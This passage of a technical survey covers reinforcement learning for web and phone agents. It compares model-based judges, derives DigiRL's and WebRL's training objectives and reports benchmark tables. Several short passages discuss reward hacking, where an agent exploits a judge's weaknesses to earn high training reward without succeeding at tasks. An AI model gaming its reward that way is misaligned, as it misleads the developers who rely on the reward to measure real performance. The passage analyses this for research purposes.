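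*OpenWebRL* used GPT-4.1 as its default judge, giving it the instruction, the agent's final response, recent screenshots, and the history of actions with the browser's feedback on them. A typical training run needed 43,200 verdicts, which cost about $545 in total, or 1.3 cents each. To avoid this expense, the team collected GPT-4.1's verdicts on 12,500 varied attempts and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to reproduce both the verdicts and the reasons for them. On 500 further attempts from different stages of training, this judge agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time.

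| Success rate (%) | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
| Trained with GPT-4.1 as judge | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| Trained with the distilled judge | 68.9 | 67.3 | 68.7 | 68.3 |

DeepShop consists of shopping tasks on live sites, each with several requirements. The two averages are almost equal, although the distilled judge led to a score about five points lower on WebVoyager and about five points higher on DeepShop.

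The team trained three agents, each with a different judge. The agent trained with an untuned Qwen3-VL-8B as its judge reached the highest training reward, but its success rate on Online-Mind2Web was substantially lower than that of the other two.

The 89.8% measures the distilled judge's agreement with GPT-4.1, not with people. Suppose GPT-4.1 matches people 88% of the time, as GPT-4o did in *Weblica*. The distilled judge disagrees with GPT-4.1 on 10.2% of attempts, and each disagreement could correct a mistake or introduce one, so its agreement with people could be anywhere from 78% to 98%. It has probably also learned some of GPT-4.1's consistent errors, which an agent could exploit under either judge.

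### Judges that look for evidence

Giving a judge more screenshots can make its verdicts worse. Wan and colleagues kept the decisive screenshot in a judge's input and added others from the same attempt. As they added more, the judge's F1 score fell. F1 combines precision (the share of approvals that are correct) with recall (the share of successes that are approved). Meaningless images that took up the same number of tokens did not have this effect, so the drop seems to come from the similar-looking screens rather than the length of the input.

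The judge SeekJudge separates finding the evidence from reading it. A single 9-billion-parameter model plays four roles. In the first two, it writes a text timeline of what changed on the screen at each step and which element the agent clicked. In the third, it reads the timeline and either reaches a verdict or picks one screenshot to ask a question about. In the fourth, it answers that question from the screenshot alone. It can ask up to eight rounds of questions. SeekJudge then scores the attempt on seven scales, such as progress and the reliability of the evidence, and classifies every step.

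People labelled only about 20 attempts for this system. Larger models, with prompts tuned partly on those labels, then judged attempts at 10,905 tasks. The 9B model learned from their outputs.

Wan and colleagues compared judges on 278 tasks, chosen because the outcome was hard to determine from the screenshots:

| Judge | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 80.3 | 84.1 | 82.2 |
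| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 87.2 | 70.3 | 77.9 |
| SeekJudge-9B | 68.6 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 74.2 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

OS-Shepherd-9B comes from OSReward, a 2026 project by Sun and colleagues to standardise the evaluation of such judges across platforms. The model has a lower F1 than SeekJudge but higher precision, which could be an advantage while an agent still fails most of the time. Wan and colleagues tested it only on recorded attempts, so its value for training is still unknown. Even people disagree about hard cases, as the human expert's score shows.

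Codex costs about a hundred times as much as the smaller judges. A judge's speed also matters, because training has to wait for the verdict. Running SeekJudge after each attempt added 18.3 seconds per round of interaction. Writing the timeline while the computer was still carrying out actions reduced this to 7.9 seconds.

Wan and colleagues then trained agents with SeekJudge's scores in place of OSWorld's own checks. They used two starting models and three groups of tasks (Chrome, presentation software and the operating system), each with 12 to 24 tasks for training and for testing. For comparison, they also trained with two other model-based judges: CUAJudge, which reads many screenshots at once, and OS-Themis, which divides the judging among several agents.

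| Source of reward | Test success, UI-TARS-1.5-7B (%) | Test success, Qwen3-VL-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 28.0 | 31.6 |
| OSWorld's checks | 22.9 | 30.2 |
| CUAJudge | 24.5 | 25.1 |
| OS-Themis | 22.5 | 25.6 |

Agents trained with SeekJudge score an average of 3.3 points higher on the test than agents trained on the checks, with a standard error of 1.15, though most of that lead comes from one of the two models. The result is still striking because the checks also scored the test, which should, if anything, have favoured the agents trained on them. Those agents did better on the training tasks, at 56.2% against 48.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B. They may have overfitted, which is easy with so few tasks.

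SeekJudge also gives a graded reward, whereas the other judges and the checks give only a yes or no. When Wan and colleagues reduced SeekJudge's reward to yes or no in one setting, test success was 35.9%, compared with 38.8% for the graded reward and 30.4% for the checks, so grading doesn't explain all of SeekJudge's lead over the checks.

### Does offline accuracy predict training gains?

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, made a judge more accurate by spelling out the criteria first. Their system, AdaptRubric, sorts the instruction into one of eight types, such as deleting something or sending a message, and retrieves a fixed checklist for that type. It then adds at most two items specific to the instruction. In one example, the agent was told to add text at the top of a note but put it below the existing text. The comparison judges approved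 the attempt because the text was there, but AdaptRubric's checklist included placement.

One study tested four judging methods on 1,409 recorded attempts, about half of them successful, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the underlying model. It also trained a phone agent, MAI-UI-8B, using each method to supply the reward. One method follows DigiRL's judge, and another comes from ZeroGUI, a 2025 training framework. The third column below is calculated from the published accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

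| Judge | Accuracy on recorded attempts (%) | Failures approved (%) | Tokens per attempt | Agent's success after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptRubric | 84.0 | 18 | 19,100 | 23.93 |
| ZeroGUI | 83.3 | 15 | 71,100 | 22.22 |
| DigiRL's method | 78.7 | 33 | 16,600 | 23.08 |
| OS-Themis | 78.7 | 13 | 173,000 | 22.22 |

The agent started at 19.70%, a figure Xiong and colleagues took from another paper. The percentages match 28, 26, 27 and 26 tasks out of 117, so the judges differ by at most two tasks, which is too few to rank them reliably. AdaptRubric also had a small advantage, because its checklists drew on 116 labelled attempts from MobileWorld, the environment where the agent then trained.

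If DigiRL's method also approved a third of failures on MobileWorld, about 60% of the attempts it approved at the start of training were failures, compared with 42% to 46% for the other three methods. Yet the agent it trained did as well as the agents trained with the other methods.

The evidence from Wan and colleagues is more favourable to offline tests. Of their three model-based judges, SeekJudge was the most accurate on recorded attempts, and the agents trained with it performed best. CUAJudge also beat OS-Themis offline, but agents trained with these two judges performed too similarly to rank. In *OpenWebRL*, the judge that agreed best with GPT-4.1 offline was also a good substitute for it in training. A large advantage on recorded attempts may therefore carry over to training, but a difference of a few points does little to predict which judge will produce better agents.

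A recorded set of attempts can't show how reliable a judge remains once an agent starts to exploit it. Using Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge led to reward hacking in OpenWebRL but apparently not in the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, even with DigiRL's lenient method. The two experiments differed in their prompts, tasks and amount of training. OpenWebRL's agents had tens of thousands of attempts to find the judge's weaknesses, whereas the agent in the other experiment, MAI-UI-8B, made only two passes over its training tasks, with four attempts at each.

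## How does DigiRL learn from old data and then from new attempts?

Filtered behaviour cloning imitates wasted steps along with useful ones, and it draws most of its examples from easy tasks. DigiRL addresses both problems with two learned value functions, using one to pick out the useful steps within an attempt and the other to prioritise successes on hard tasks. The agent still learns by imitation, which avoids negative weights and the instability they can cause with old data.

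### Advantage-weighted regression

DigiRL is based on advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an algorithm that Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* and tested on simulated bodies, such as a humanoid learning a spin kick. Suppose a policy $\mu$ has collected some data. AWR looks for a new policy $\pi$ that takes better actions than $\mu$ but stays close to it:

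$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]\le\epsilon$$

The states come from $\mu$'s data because nobody has run $\pi$ yet. This approximation works only while the two policies visit similar states, which is the reason for the KL constraint. The problem has an exact solution:

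$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(A^\mu(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the temperature $\beta$ controls how far the new policy moves from the old one. On the orders page from the online shop, "Clear all" had an advantage of 0.2 and "Dashboard" had one of −0.3. Suppose the old policy clicks "Clear all" 30% of the time, "Dashboard" 20% of the time, and takes actions with an advantage of zero the other 50% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of "Clear all" rises only to 36%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to 81%, and the probability of "Dashboard" falls to almost zero.

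A neural network can't simply adopt these probabilities, so AWR trains it to approximate them:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(A^\mu(s,a)/\beta\big)\big]$$

This is behaviour cloning with a weight on each recorded action. Old data is easy to reuse because the method doesn't need the action probabilities of the old policy $\mu$, since the data already contains each action about as often as $\mu$ took it. In each round, Peng and colleagues add new trajectories to a replay buffer, fit a value function to the outcomes in the buffer, and fit the policy to the weighted actions. When the buffer holds data from many earlier policies, $\mu$ is a mixture of them, and the value function estimates their average success.

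The exponential weights have two drawbacks. A low temperature lets a few actions dominate training, which is why Peng and colleagues cap the weights, while a high one turns AWR into plain behaviour cloning. The weights are also never zero, so AWR makes a bad action more likely if it is the only one recorded for a screen. Live websites often produce screens with only one recorded action, because two screenshots are seldom identical.

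AWR may also keep the policy too close to the behavior in its training data. *Digi-Q* (2025), which trains a value function for single actions, tested AWR on phone shopping tasks. AWR had a 19.4% success rate, compared with 25.0% for the policy that had collected the data, and *Digi-Q* suggests that AWR was too conservative. But staying too close to the earlier policy would leave the success rate near 25%, so it doesn't explain the drop.

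### A filter in place of the weights

To avoid tuning $\beta$, Bai and colleagues replace the exponential with a yes-or-no decision. The agent imitates a step if its estimated advantage is high enough and ignores it otherwise:

$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{filter}(\nu)}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s, I)\big]$$

Here $\nu$ is the stored experience. The loss is the same as in filtered behaviour cloning, so the two methods differ only in the filter.

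One could estimate a step's advantage as the final outcome minus the value of the screen before the step. On a phone with live websites, though, a pop-up or a page that fails to load can ruin an attempt after a perfectly good click, so this estimate is noisy. Another option is to compare the values of the screens before and after the step. This is less noisy, but it inherits any mistakes in the value function. DigiRL combines the two:

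$$A^{\text{step}}_t = \lambda^{T-t} r_T + \big(1-\lambda^{T-t} r_T\big)\big(V^{\text{step}}(s_{t+1}, I) + r_t - V^{\text{step}}(s_t, I)\big)$$

In this formula, $T$ is the last step of the attempt, $r_T$ is the outcome, and $r_t$ is zero before the last step. Bai and colleagues set the decay $\lambda$ to 0.5. The agent imitates a step if $A^{\text{step}}_t > 1/H$, where $H$ is the maximum number of steps. (They also write $H$ for the last step, although an attempt can end early.) They don't derive the threshold, but it can be read as the average rise per step when the value climbs from 0 to 1 over $H$ steps.

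For example, if $H = 10$, the threshold is 0.1. In a successful attempt, the outcome contributes $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the score of a step with two more steps after it. If the step raises the value from 0.5 to 0.6, its score is $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.325$, and the agent imitates it. If the value falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the score is $0.25 - 0.75 \times 0.3 = 0.025$, and the filter drops the step even though the attempt succeeded.

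Solving the same inequality for other steps shows how quickly the influence of the outcome fades:

| Steps left in a successful attempt | Contribution of the outcome | The step passes if the value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | does anything |
| 1 | 0.5 | falls by less than 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.25 | falls by less than 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.125 | falls by less than 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.063 | rises by more than 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.002 | rises by more than 0.098 |

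In a successful attempt, the final reward is therefore enough for the last few steps to pass, while earlier steps depend on the value function. In a failed attempt, $r_T$ is 0, so a step passes only if the value rises by more than 0.1. A good opening move can still pass this test, whereas filtered behaviour cloning discards every step of a failed attempt.

### Which attempts to learn from

The second value function, $V^{\text{instruct}}(I)$, estimates the chance of success from the instruction alone. Before looking at single steps, DigiRL scores each attempt by how much better it went than expected:

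$$A^{\text{instruct}} = r_T - V^{\text{instruct}}(I)$$

It then keeps the highest-scoring fraction $p$ of the stored attempts. Take again an agent that completes one task 90% of the time and another 5% of the time:

| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Success on the hard task | 0.95 |
| Success on the easy task | 0.10 |
| Failure on the hard task | −0.05 |
| Failure on the easy task | −0.90 |

If the filter keeps the best 20 of 100 attempts at each task, the five successes on the hard task make up a quarter of the training data instead of about a twentieth.

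Successes score at least zero and failures at most zero, so a failure is selected only if there are too few successes to fill the quota. Failures on the hardest tasks are then selected first, but their steps must still pass the step-level test. How often this happens depends on $p$, which Bai and colleagues leave out of their list of hyperparameters. DigiRL never directly trains the agent to avoid an action. It uses failures mainly to train the two value functions, which then affect which steps and attempts are selected.

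Bai and colleagues call this an automatic curriculum, but the filter chooses among finished attempts and doesn't change which tasks the agent tries next. It is also vulnerable to the judge's mistakes, because it gives the highest scores to approved attempts at tasks where the agent almost always fails, and the judge's approvals are least reliable on those tasks. Some tasks in the experiment were impossible, such as opening an Amazon app that wasn't installed. If the judge wrongly approved an attempt at one of those, the filter would rank it among the most valuable in the store.

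### Training the value functions

Both value functions learn to predict the outcome with a cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification:

$$L(V) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_T \log V + (1-r_T)\log(1-V)\big]$$

AWR uses the squared error $(r_T - V)^2$ instead. With enough data, both losses lead to the true chance of success, but they correct mistakes at different speeds. A network usually keeps such an estimate between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function. If it gives a task a 1% chance of success and the agent then completes it, the gradient at the sigmoid's input is about 50 times larger with cross-entropy than with squared error. The value function therefore adjusts much faster to a rare success on a hard task when it is trained with cross-entropy.

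### The whole algorithm

The agent starts from AutoUI-Base, which was already trained on the demonstrations in Android in the Wild. The image encoder, which has 1.1 billion of the model's 1.3 billion parameters, stays frozen, so training changes only the smaller language model. The value functions are small two-layer networks that use features from the same image encoder and from a text encoder.

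In the offline phase:

1. AutoUI-Base attempts the training tasks, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judges the results.
2. The value functions learn to predict the verdicts.
3. DigiRL selects all the successful attempts. It skips the task-level filter here to make full use of the data.
4. The agent imitates the selected steps. The step-level filter presumably applies, because without it this phase would be filtered behaviour cloning.

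The online phase repeats the following steps:

1. The current agent makes 16 new attempts, with enough randomness to vary its actions.
2. Gemini judges them, and they join the old attempts in the replay buffer.
3. Both value functions get five updates on the outcomes.
4. The task-level filter keeps the top fraction $p$ of the attempts.
5. The step-level filter keeps the steps of those attempts that score above $1/H$.
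6. The agent gets 20 updates on the remaining steps, in batches of 128.

In each round, sixteen attempts of about ten steps each give DigiRL around 160 new steps. If every update uses one batch, the agent trains on 2,560 samples per round, so it must reuse old steps heavily. This reuse makes DigiRL off-policy even in its online phase.

### The experiment

Bai and colleagues used two groups of tasks from Android in the Wild. The General group has 545 training tasks, such as finding the rent for a two-bedroom apartment in Denver, each limited to 10 steps. The Web Shopping group has 438 training tasks, each limited to 20 steps. They tested on another 96 tasks from each group.

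The offline-to-online runs started with 500 to 600 stored attempts and added about 1,000 new ones. To make the comparison fair, the offline-only runs had a similar total of about 1,300 to 1,550 attempts, all from AutoUI-Base. With up to 64 emulators on 128 processors, the system completed 3.55 attempts per minute, so 1,000 attempts would take a little under five hours.

| Test success (%) | General | Web Shopping |
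|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V with the AppAgent prompting method | 17.7 | 8.3 |
| CogAgent, 18 billion parameters | 25.0 | 38.5 |
| AutoUI-Base, the starting point | 14.6 | 17.7 |
| Filtered behaviour cloning, offline only | 50.7 ± 1.8 | 45.8 ± 0.9 |
| DigiRL, offline only | 62.8 ± 1.0 | 45.8 ± 6.6 |
| Filtered behaviour cloning, offline-to-online | 61.5 ± 1.1 | 57.8 ± 2.6 |
| DigiRL, offline-to-online | 71.9 ± 1.1 | 67.2 ± 1.5 |

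The ± figures are standard deviations over three offline runs or two online runs. Most of the improvement over the starting point comes from simply training on the agent's own attempts, since filtered behaviour cloning alone adds about 40 points or more in the online setting. DigiRL's filters add another 10.4 points on General and 9.4 on Web Shopping, or nine to ten tasks out of 96.

On Web Shopping, new attempts helped at least as much as the better filter. Replacing part of the old data with new attempts improved filtered behaviour cloning by 12 points and DigiRL by 21.4. The new attempts came from both a better agent and a more recent version of the websites, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

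The offline evidence for DigiRL is weaker than the table suggests. DigiRL and filtered behaviour cloning tie on Web Shopping. On General, DigiRL leads by 12 points according to Gemini, but people who checked each method's best run found success rates of 56.3% for DigiRL and 55.2% for filtered behaviour cloning. Gemini had overrated that DigiRL run by about seven points, its largest error on General. Human checks support DigiRL's lead online. Its best runs scored 70.0% on General and 68.8% on Web Shopping, compared with 59.4% and 61.5% for filtered behaviour cloning.

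The Web Shopping test covers only five websites and three operations, so it can't show much about how the agent handles unfamiliar tasks. When *MobileGUI-RL* (2025) adapted DigiRL's evaluation to test another phone agent, it found so many duplicates among the shopping tasks that it merged them into a set of 150. DigiRL's score therefore mostly measures how reliably the agent repeats a routine it has practised.

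These tasks are also easy by current standards. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports a 100% success rate on AndroidWorld, a newer phone benchmark, with a system that divides each task among several agents.

### Which parts made the difference

Bai and colleagues tested the components on Web Shopping by removing or replacing them, with runs of up to about 600 attempts:

| Comparison | Reported difference |
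|---|---|
| Cross-entropy or squared error for the value functions | Cross-entropy improves performance by about 12% |
| With or without step-level advantages | Step-level advantages improve efficiency by 12% |
| Task-level filter alone or filtered behaviour cloning | The filter speeds up learning by about 25% |
| Hard filter or exponential weights | About equal, after extensive tuning of the temperature |
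| Full DigiRL or plain AWR | DigiRL does better |

The percentages combine performance and speed, so they don't show which component matters most. Judging by the fourth row, the hard filter's main benefit seems to be convenience. If so, the full method's advantage over plain AWR must come from better advantage estimates and the choice of attempts.

The offline phase mainly saves time. In a separate comparison on General, agents that skipped it learned more slowly, but their final success rate was not clearly different.

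When Bai and colleagues raised the step limit from 10 to 20 on General tasks, DigiRL and filtered behaviour cloning both learned faster, and DigiRL stayed about 100 attempts ahead. In *WebGym*, by contrast, the largest gain came from shorter limits. The results may differ because DigiRL's agent started out much weaker and needed the extra steps to succeed at all. A higher limit also lowers DigiRL's threshold of $1/H$, but filtered behaviour cloning has no such threshold and improved too.

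If the step-level filter removes wasted steps, DigiRL's trained agent should finish sooner. On General, its successful attempts averaged 4.4 and 5.0 steps in the two runs, against 6.6 and 6.1 for filtered behaviour cloning. On Web Shopping, DigiRL averaged 7.2 and 6.6 steps and filtered behaviour cloning 6.9 and 9.6, so the difference depends on a single run.

### How the agents failed

Bai and colleagues sorted the failures into three groups: the agent didn't recover from a mistake, got stuck on the right path, or stopped at the wrong goal. Reinforcement learning reduced all three, most consistently the failures to recover. AutoUI, for instance, accidentally turned on voice input while looking for the In-N-Out menu and stayed there until it ran out of steps. After DigiRL training, an agent that took a wrong turn often went back to an earlier screen and tried again.

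Bai and colleagues attribute this to practice on the agent's own mistakes. The value function may reinforce the effect, because returning from a dead end to a useful screen raises the estimated chance of success and so passes the filter. However, the researchers sorted the failures themselves, and the categories leave room for judgement. For example, a wrong search page could count as a mistake without recovery or as a wrong goal.

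GPT-4V failed in a different way. When asked to search for a computer on newegg.com, it made a sensible plan but couldn't carry out the taps. It typed the search into Google, never reached Newegg, and reasoned as if it were already there.

### When the websites change

In the June 2024 test of drift, the copy of the agent that kept training got more practice as well as newer pages, so the gap between it and the frozen copy overstates the effect of the changing websites. The frozen copy's decline within days is better evidence of that effect, because that agent had not changed.

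Drift also affects comparisons between papers. When *Digi-Q* repeated the DigiRL experiment for its 2025 comparison, the online version scored 74.5% on General, close to the original result, but 57.3% on Web Shopping, ten points lower than the original. *Digi-Q* notes that some shopping sites had started to block agents. Blocking can't be the whole explanation, because the score of AutoUI, the starting model, rose from 17.7% to 25.0%. DigiRL's total gain on Web Shopping thus shrank from 49.5 points to 32.3.

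DigiRL's offline lead over filtered behaviour cloning was smaller in the same rerun, at 4.5 points on General and 3.8 on Web Shopping, both within the variation between DigiRL's own runs. *Digi-Q* did not rerun filtered behaviour cloning online, so DigiRL's online lead of about ten points still depends on the two original runs for each group of tasks.

DigiRL waits for all its machines to finish their attempts before it updates the agent, so the fast ones stand idle. This wastes a lot of time because, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DistRL*, one task can take a hundred times as long as another. Their later system lets each machine work at its own pace, and it collected data 2.4 times as fast as the best synchronous alternative. Some attempts therefore come from an outdated version of the agent, and the training algorithm has to correct for this. With a model the same size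 as DigiRL's, they report a success rate 20% higher, in relative terms, than earlier methods on general Android tasks.

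## How does WebRL generate its own tasks and keep what it has learned?

DigiRL's agent practises the same few hundred instructions throughout its training, including those it always fails. Before each round of practice in WebRL, GPT-4o writes new tasks modelled on the ones the agent failed. But a model that trains on one set of tasks after another tends to lose skills it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Much of the rest of WebRL is designed to prevent this.

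### One phase of training

Qi and colleagues warm-start the model by fine-tuning it for one epoch (a single pass) on the 1,186 training examples in WebArena-Lite. The fine-tuned model becomes the *actor*, or policy, and a copy with a new output layer becomes the *critic*, WebRL's value function. The actor then attempts the training tasks, and the instructions it fails go into a failure set.

Eight phases follow, each with the same steps:

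1. GPT-4o receives instructions from the failure set and writes new ones for the same website.
2. The critic estimates the chance of success at each new task from its starting page. Only tasks with an estimate between 0.05 and 0.75 stay.
3. GPT-4o, with a different prompt, removes tasks that the website doesn't support. The first three steps repeat until there are 500 tasks.
4. The actor attempts the 500 tasks.
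5. The ORM marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
6. The actor and the critic train for one epoch on the new attempts and on selected actions from a replay buffer of earlier successes. There may be up to twice as much old data as new.
7. The new successes join the replay buffer, and the instructions of the failed attempts join the failure set.

The agent therefore practises on 4,000 generated tasks in total. GPT-4o is prompted to write tasks about as difficult as the examples. The tasks should still get harder, because the examples are tasks the agent has failed and the critic removes variants that have become easy. Some new tasks are clearer rather than harder. In one case, the agent failed a task in the first phase but succeeded at a later version that specified yearly intervals. Practice on the clear version may also help with the vague one.

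Qi and colleagues read through generated tasks and wrote rules for GPT-4o to identify the impossible ones. For example, the map site can't show the weather or book a hotel, and the shop can't track a delivery. The researchers also prompt GPT-4o to reuse names from the example tasks when it generates new ones, which avoids requests for products the shop doesn't sell.

Reusing names probably also limits the variety of the tasks. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) describes a similar curriculum, also based on failed training tasks, that stopped after six phases because new tasks were adding less and less. More phases might still have improved that agent.

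GPT-4o could write useful training tasks even though it completed only 13.9% of the WebArena-Lite test tasks itself. The wording of its prompt made little difference. Agents trained with three versions of the prompt scored 40.6%, 42.4% and 43.6%.

The filtering is less reliable than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the critic's output layer is still random when it filters the tasks for the first phase, so its early estimates can't be very informative. The ORM's mistakes can also affect later tasks. If it wrongly rejects a success, that instruction joins the failure set, and GPT-4o may then write more tasks of a kind the ORM can't judge correctly.

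### Deriving the policy loss

WebRL's objective is the expected outcome minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the actor from the end of the previous phase:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big)\Big]$$

These formulas omit the instruction $I$. The log-ratio averaged over the policy's own actions is the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence.

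Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest value of this objective that any policy can reach from page $s$ onwards. If action $a$ leads to page $s'$, the best policy on page $s$ maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + V^*(s') - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)}{\beta}\Big)$$

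Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s) = A^*(s,a)$$

So the best policy changes the probability of each action by a factor that depends only on the action's advantage and on $\beta$. WebRL trains the actor to satisfy this equation on the recorded actions, by least squares:

$$L(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} - A(s,a)\Big)^2\Big]$$

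Here $\nu$ is the mixture of new and replayed experience, and $A$ is an estimate of $A^*$ from the critic. The gradient shows what the loss does to a single action:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\Big(A(s,a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big]$$

At the start of a phase, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same, so the log-ratio is zero and each action is weighted by its advantage, as in an ordinary policy gradient. As the actor changes, the log-ratio moves towards $A/\beta$ and the weight shrinks, reaching zero once the action's probability has changed by a factor of $e^{A/\beta}$.

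WebRL can safely give actions a negative weight because each action's log-probability has a target. Lowering it past that target raises the loss again, so training doesn't push the log-probability down indefinitely.

The derivation assumes, among other approximations, that an action always leads to the same next page. *From r to Q* (2024), which develops this kind of analysis for language models, also assumes deterministic transitions. The assumption is exact when a model writes text, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. It is reasonable for WebArena's self-hosted sites but less so for live ones.

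$V^*$ also measures the value of the best possible policy and includes the KL penalty, whereas the critic only learns to predict whether attempts like those in its training data succeed. Qi and colleagues argue that the update still improves the policy if the network fits its targets closely and adding old successes doesn't make the data worse than what the current policy generates.

### Why not AWR, PPO or DPO?

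WebRL's exact solution has the same form as AWR's, but AWR keeps the trained policy close to whatever policy collected the data, while WebRL keeps it close to the previous phase's actor. The more important difference is how the network learns from a recorded action.

Suppose the data contains only one action for the orders page, the click on "Dashboard" with its advantage of −0.3. With $\beta = 1$, both methods compute $e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$. AWR trains the agent to imitate the bad click with a weight of 0.74, which makes the click more likely. WebRL multiplies the old policy's probability by 0.74, so if that policy clicked "Dashboard" 20% of the time, the target is 14.8%.

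Qi and colleagues reject PPO because it is an on-policy algorithm and needs too many new attempts. Developers often use PPO to optimise the same KL-constrained objective when tuning chatbots on human preferences, but chatbots can produce new attempts faster because they don't have to wait for pages to load.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also starts from that objective, but doesn't need to estimate rewards or values. It trains on pairs of outputs for the same input, one better than the other. For a web agent, this would mean trying two different actions on the same page and following each to its outcome. Qi and colleagues consider this impractical because it is hard to return a website to an earlier state, although *Agent Q* did use DPO to train a web agent.

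These are arguments rather than experimental results, since Qi and colleagues did not include PPO or DPO among their baselines.

### Why only successes enter the replay buffer

The critic supplies the advantage of each step. Like DigiRL, WebRL combines the change in value after the step with the final outcome:

$$A(s_t,a_t) = \lambda\big(r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big) + (1-\lambda)\big(r_T - V(s_t)\big)$$

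With $\lambda = 0.5$, the two parts count equally. Suppose a click takes the agent from a page with a value of 0.4 to one with a value of 0.6. If the attempt succeeds, the advantage of the click is

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times (1-0.4) = 0.4$$

If the attempt fails, it is

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times (0-0.4) = -0.1$$

Both attempts include the same good click, but in the second it gets a negative advantage because something went wrong later.

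With new attempts, these errors cancel out. If the critic is right, 60% of attempts succeed from the second page, so the average advantage is $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, which equals the rise in value. But as the agent improves, an old failure counts more heavily against the good steps in it. Suppose the same two pages now have values of 0.7 and 0.9. The click still raises the value by 0.2, but replaying the old failure gives it an advantage of $0.5 \times 0.2 - 0.5 \times 0.7 = -0.25$.

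WebRL therefore stores only successful attempts in its buffer and uses failed ones only in the phase in which they happened. When Qi and colleagues also stored failed attempts, the agent improved more slowly and less steadily. DigiRL, by contrast, would give the click from the first example a score of 0.2 in a failed attempt, which is enough to pass its step-level filter.

Storing only successes leads to the opposite error. If a wrong click lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.3 but the agent recovers and finishes the task, the click gets an advantage of $-0.1 + 0.25 = 0.15$. WebRL then reinforces the mistake, as filtered behaviour cloning does, but less strongly than it reinforces a useful step in the same attempt.

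The critic also trains on the replayed successes, and the agent did better this way than when the critic trained only on new attempts. But successes then make up a larger share of the critic's training data than of the current agent's attempts, so the critic's estimates are probably too high, including those used to choose which new tasks to keep.

### Which old actions to replay

WebRL replays individual actions rather than whole trajectories, and selects them by how likely the actor from the previous phase is to produce them. It measures this with *perplexity*, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the action's tokens. WebRL keeps actions with a perplexity between 1/0.95 (about 1.05) and 1/0.5 (2), which corresponds to a mean token probability between 50% and 95%. Actions below this perplexity range are so familiar that the agent has little left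 to learn from them, while those above it are very unlike what the agent does now.

Small differences in token probability compound over a whole action. For an action of 20 tokens, a model that gives each token an average probability of 95% would write exactly that text 36% of the time. With an average of 50%, it would do so about once in a million tries. The upper limit is less extreme than this suggests, because the agent's output includes a comment describing the element, which the agent could word differently while still making the same click.

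Qi and colleagues tested the filter in the first phase of training:

| Old actions included | Success on WebArena-Lite (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 29.1 |
| Perplexity below 1.05 | 27.9 |
| Perplexity from 1.05 to 2 | 31.5 |
| Perplexity above 2 | 23.0 |

Very unfamiliar actions seem to be the worst choice to replay. The filter beat replaying everything by only four tasks out of 165, which could be chance.

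### Results on WebArena-Lite

| Success rate (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.8 | 6.1 | 12.7 |
| Behaviour cloning (warm start) | 20.6 | 22.4 | 23.0 |
| Filtered behaviour cloning | 23.0 | 24.8 | – |
| AWR | 28.5 | 27.9 | – |
| DigiRL | 30.3 | 31.5 | – |
| WebRL | 42.4 | 43.0 | 49.1 |

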